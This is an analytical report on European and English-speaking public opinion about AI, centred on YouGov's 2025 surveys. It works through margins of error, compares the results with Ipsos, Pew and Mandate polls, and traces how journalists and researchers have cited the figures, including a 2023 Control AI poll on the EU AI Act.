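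*The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reported the poll in Euronews on 29 November, the day after fieldwork ended and while the talks were still going on. Member states' representatives were due to discuss the foundation-model rules that Friday, 1 December, the date of Control AI's release. Davies presented the poll alongside an open letter to the French, Italian and German leaders that argued against letting AI companies regulate themselves.

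The article overstated the result. Davies wrote that over 80% wanted model creators to be liable "instead of shifting the blame" to smaller businesses and users, which leaves out the answer "partly". The article also describes "1,000 respondents" in the four countries, but YouGov interviewed more than 1,000 in each, or 4,393 in total.

In December 2023, negotiators agreed on an Act that included binding rules for general-purpose models. Control AI's release and Davies's article came out before the deal, so neither is evidence that the poll influenced it.

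Control AI later used the same survey in a campaign against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Control AI's *Poll Results* reports that 77% in France, 74% in Italy and 82% in Spain supported a ban on non-consensual deepfakes. It also cites a separate YouGov poll of 2,086 adults in Britain on 18 and 19 October 2023, in which 69% wanted the government to regulate state-of-the-art AI.

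The Control AI survey was almost certainly a separate client poll rather than part of EuroTrack. Neither Control AI page mentions EuroTrack. YouGov interviewed about half as many Germans as it usually does for EuroTrack, polled Britain a month earlier, and left out Denmark and Sweden, both EuroTrack countries at the time.

The Control AI results therefore cannot be treated as earlier answers to the 2025 trade-off question. In 2023, 68% of Germans wanted companies to register training runs, and in 2025, 59% preferred effective regulation to free development. Support may have fallen, but the 2025 question offered an alternative and mentioned a downside, and either change alone could have lowered the figure.

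## How far can the countries be compared, and how have the results been cited?

The gap between Spain or Denmark and Britain on AI's benefits is far too large to be due to sampling error, but several smaller gaps in the August 2025 study could be. YouGov's main conclusion was that English-speaking countries are more negative about AI than Western European ones. The evidence for this is strong when Britain and the United States are compared with Germany and Spain. It is weaker for France and Canada, and other pollsters disagree about Italy. Journalists and researchers have cited YouGov's AI figures, but no known article or paper attributes an AI figure to EuroTrack.

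### Sampling error on the benefits question

A different sample of Danes would have given slightly different answers. The usual margin of error shows how far chance could move a result in 95% of samples, assuming that the pollster picks people at random. For a gap between two countries, the formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p is the share giving an answer in each country and n is the number of people interviewed there. In August, 42% of 947 Danes and 31% of 1,002 French respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The margin of error for the difference is 4.3 points, so the 11-point gap is much too large to be due to chance. Germany (35% of 2,316) and Italy (36% of 1,035) differ by one point, with a margin of 3.5, so it is unclear which is higher.

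One answer's lead over another in the same country needs a different formula. Nobody can choose both answers, so when chance raises one figure it tends to lower the other, and the lead is less certain than either figure alone:

margin = 1.96 × √( (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n )

In France, 31% saw more benefits and 27% saw more drawbacks. That 4-point lead has a margin of error of 4.7 points, so the true lead could be zero.

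YouGov's weighting makes the real margins of error wider, because estimates are less precise when some people count for more than others. YouGov published the details needed to calculate this effect for the American part of the study, where the weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.851. A standard approximation multiplies the margin by √(1 + 0.851²), or about 1.31. For 1,128 people, this raises the margin from 2.9 points to 3.8, the figure YouGov gives. The sample was about as precise as a random sample of 650 people.

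YouGov's August table gives no such figure for the European countries. The European weights may well vary less, since the American weighting also adjusted for race and for voting in two elections. In the German table from the European Political Monthly, adjusting for age alone would widen the margin of error by about 1%. The last column below applies the American factor to all countries as a cautious estimate.

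| Comparison on the benefits question | Gap in points | Margin, random sample | Margin, American weighting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark and France, benefits | 11 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Germany and Italy, benefits | 1 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| France and Britain, benefits | 3 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| France, lead of benefits over drawbacks | 4 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Britain, lead of drawbacks over benefits | 3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
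| France's balance and Britain's balance | 7 | 5.7 | 7.5 |

Even the wider margins are only nominal, because the formulas assume that everyone had a known chance of selection, whereas YouGov interviews volunteers from its online panel. If the panel is unrepresentative, a larger sample does not correct the bias.

This matters less for comparisons between countries than for the percentages themselves. If the Danish and French panels overrepresent AI enthusiasts to the same degree, the gap between them is still accurate, but if the degree differs, the comparison is distorted. *How People Around the World View AI*, a report by the American research organisation Pew Research Center, finds that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. An online panel may therefore make a country look more enthusiastic than it is, especially if many people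 there rarely use the internet.

Translation can add further error, as the Spanish and Italian answers on job security may illustrate. It also complicates YouGov's main comparison, because people in the four English-speaking countries could answer in the original language, while the other five countries needed translations. Translation probably doesn't explain the whole contrast, since five separate translations are unlikely to have all shifted the answers in the same direction, but it could easily account for a few points in one country.

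### Are English-speaking countries more negative?

In Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, 25–28% thought AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 31–49% in the five Western European countries. In the English-speaking countries, 31–36% thought the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, compared with what YouGov reports as 14–27% in the Western European countries.

But France is close to the boundary. Its balance of opinion is +4, 7 points above Britain's and Canada's −3. The largest gap in the ranking is 14 points, between Italy and Denmark, which are both in the Western European group.

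YouGov also describes the English-speaking countries as more negative across all 17 areas of life in the study. That may be fair as a general tendency, but it has exceptions. On the running of government, France's net score of −20 equalled Britain's and was below Australia's −15. On news and the media, 51% of Germans thought AI had done harm, compared with 49% of Americans and 44% of Canadians.

The contrast is even weaker in the autumn 2025 surveys that English and colleagues draw on. On AI's effect on the economy, France had a net score of −14, lower than Britain (−10), the United States (−6), Australia (−2) and Canada (+7). On society, Canada's −2 was better than Germany's −5 and France's −13. Britain and the United States were the most negative on society, at −23 each, so the remaining contrast is mostly between those two countries and continental Europe, with France closer to them than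 its neighbours are.

The polling company Ipsos had reported a similar split before YouGov began its August interviews. It surveyed 23,000 adults in 30 countries, and the Guardian covered the results on 6 June in *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds* (Booth, 2025). In the five English-speaking countries that Ipsos groups together, which include Ireland, 61–67% of people said products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with 40–55% in the ten other European countries (Ipsos, 2025).

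However, Ipsos also asked whether such products have more benefits than drawbacks, which is much closer to YouGov's question. The split nearly disappears in the answers to this Ipsos question, with 41% agreeing in France, 42% in the United States, 43% in Britain and 47% in Australia.

Pew Research Center asked people in its *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows their answers beside those from the other two pollsters. Neither Ipsos nor Pew included Denmark.

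| | YouGov: benefits minus drawbacks | Ipsos: AI makes me nervous | Ipsos: more benefits than drawbacks | Pew: more concerned | Pew: more excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | +31 | 51% | 53% | 39% | 19% |
| Italy | +14 | 44% | 53% | 50% | 12% |
| Germany | +11 | 46% | 49% | 29% | 17% |
| France | +4 | 50% | 41% | 35% | 15% |
| Britain | −3 | 61% | 43% | 39% | 13% |
| Canada | −3 | 64% | 40% | 45% | 9% |
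| Australia | −8 | 67% | 47% | 49% | 13% |
| United States | −11 | 64% | 42% | 50% | 10% |

Pew's results mostly agree with YouGov's when concern is subtracted from excitement. The difference is −12 for Germany, −20 for France and Spain, and between −26 and −40 for the English-speaking countries. Italy is the exception, because its −38 falls within the English-speaking range. On concern alone, the two surveys appear to conflict, since Italy shares the highest level with the United States and Spain has the same level as Britain.

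A later survey also supports the contrast. In September 2026 an article in Social Europe, an online politics magazine, reported that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. The pollster Mandate collected the data independently of YouGov, questioning nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. However, the survey covers only two English-speaking countries, and the 35% is an average that could hide exceptions such as France or Italy.

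The reason for this difference is less clear. Ipsos suggests that low trust in government to regulate AI could explain some of the nervousness in the United States, where only 31% trust it to do so responsibly. Japan does not fit this pattern. Trust is almost as low there, at 32%, yet the Japanese were the least nervous of all 30 publics.

Pew's figures on trust don't fit either. In its survey, 64% of Canadians and 65% of Australians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 47% of the French and 37% of Italians. In the Ipsos survey, Italians were more trusting than Canadians, by 50% to 40%. This may be partly because Ipsos asked about "the government" and Pew about the country, but that difference in wording is a weak explanation.

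### Why do the surveys disagree about Italy?

In the Ipsos survey, Italians were the least nervous about AI among the eight countries in the table, and joint first in seeing more benefits than drawbacks. Italians also leaned positive in YouGov's survey, but in Pew's, half were more concerned than excited.

Timing is a poor explanation for the disagreement between the surveys, because Ipsos did all its interviews between 21 March and 4 April 2025, while Pew was also interviewing people outside the United States (8 January to 26 April). Opinion could have changed by August, when YouGov asked, but the disagreement already existed in the spring.

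The wording probably matters more. Someone can believe that AI will do more good than harm and still feel more worried than excited about its spread. That would explain why Pew's figures are more negative than YouGov's everywhere. In Spain, YouGov found that people who saw more benefits than drawbacks led those who saw more drawbacks by 31 points, but Pew found twice as many people mainly concerned as mainly excited.

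It doesn't explain why Italy moves so much further than Spain or Germany. A difference in translation could, but the natural words for "concerned" in Italian and Spanish, *preoccupato* and *preocupado*, are almost the same, and only 39% of Spaniards chose that answer.

YouGov's American results show how much a question's wording can affect the answers. Between 8 and 11 August 2025, YouGov asked 1,122 Americans whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative, and 32% expected them to be positive. Less than a week later, 25% of another American sample said the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. This 7-point difference within one country is more than twice the gap between France and Britain.

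The interviewing method might also explain the Italian result. Pew telephoned people in Italy, as it did in Spain, France, Germany, the UK and Canada, while Ipsos surveyed adults under 75 online. A telephone survey can reach people who are older or seldom online, and Pew found more concern among older adults in 18 of its 25 countries, as well as among people with less education. But the method was the same in Spain and Germany, so it could explain the Italian result only if online surveys miss more people in Italy than elsewhere, or if the people they miss there are more worried.

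That seems plausible, perhaps combined with the wording, but it is unproven. Asking YouGov's Italian panel Pew's question would largely settle it. Until then, Italy is a weak example of European optimism about AI.

Pew also used different interviewing methods in the English-speaking countries, which makes their results harder to compare. In Australia and the United States it surveyed panels recruited by random sampling, mostly online, while in Britain and Canada it interviewed people by telephone. Concern was higher in the two countries with panels, so the difference in method may explain part of the gap between Britain and the United States.

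### "Drawbacks" reported as "risks"

YouGov itself made the most consequential mistake in citing the August study. English and colleagues report that people were asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its "risks", but the American questionnaire and YouGov's original article both use "drawbacks". A risk is something bad that might happen, while a drawback can be a disadvantage that already exists, such as worse customer service.

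The change in wording could mislead anyone looking for a trend. The Brookings review cites an October 2023 survey in which 48% of people in the UK thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits and 38% thought the opposite. English and colleagues give 31% and 28% for Britain in 2025, but YouGov's question used different words and also let people answer that benefits and drawbacks were about equal, which reduces both figures. A reader who took both surveys to be about risks might conclude that pessimism had fallen by 17 points in two years. The Brookings review warns that differences in terminology can produce vastly different responses.

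The paper is also more careful than the original article. It describes the public as split in Britain, Canada and France, and as leaning towards drawbacks only in the United States and Australia. The margins of error support that description better than a clean division by language.

### Does English-speaking opinion foreshadow Europe's?

English and colleagues also suggest that opinion in English-speaking countries "may serve as an early warning system" for the EU. Their reason is that these countries have often gone through social, commercial and political changes several years before continental Europe.

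The August study can't test this, because it measured each country only once. Researchers would need to ask the same questions in both groups of countries over several years. English-speaking opinion would have to turn negative first, and European opinion would have to follow after a fairly regular delay. Researchers would also have to rule out a shared cause, such as a new chatbot that alarmed people in both groups at the same time. They would have to rule out a lasting cultural difference too, since in that case European opinion would never catch up.

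Weekly personal use of AI was much lower in Britain than in Spain or the Netherlands, which doesn't support the idea that Britons were more negative because they had encountered AI sooner. If that were the reason, one would expect them to use it more. Americans and Canadians, at 37% each, were also behind Spain. Mandate found a similar order for chatbots, with weekly use at 37% in Britain, 47% in the United States and 65% in Spain.

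A version based on harm would be easier to defend. Social Europe argues that the job losses attributed to AI have not yet begun in Europe, and that people may find it easier to embrace a technology whose harms are still hypothetical. If that is right, European opinion should worsen once such losses arrive, first in the countries and occupations they hit, but nobody has yet reported that pattern.

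### Who cites EuroTrack?

In November 2025 Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz reported European views of AI for Euronews and identified their source only as "a recent YouGov survey". The seven countries they list, and the 73% of Spaniards in favour of regulation, show that the survey was the European Political Monthly and not EuroTrack, which does not cover Poland, Romania or the Netherlands.

Their article may also have mixed up two questions. It says half of Spaniards expect AI to help European economic growth, but 50% is YouGov's figure for Spaniards who saw a positive effect on society. The 22% it gives for France comes from the question on growth. If the Spanish figure came from the question on society, the article compares the two countries using answers to different questions.

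Policy and academic work has mostly used other data. The British government commissioned a survey from Deltapoll for its 2023 summit. The University of Exeter study used YouGov for fieldwork, but the countries it covered included Hungary, Poland, the Netherlands and Austria. Brookings published its review in April 2025, too early to include the August results, and the review does not mention YouGov or EuroTrack.

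The Brookings review may still include YouGov data. It mentions a May 2023 survey in which 64% of UK adults expected AI and robotics to eliminate more jobs than they create, 14% were worried about their current job and 22% about their future career. YouGov asked almost the same three questions in August 2025, so it may well have run the 2023 survey too.

Citations of this kind are hard to trace, and parliamentary briefings and academic journals could contain more of them. Few are likely to name EuroTrack, because YouGov didn't use that name for its AI results.
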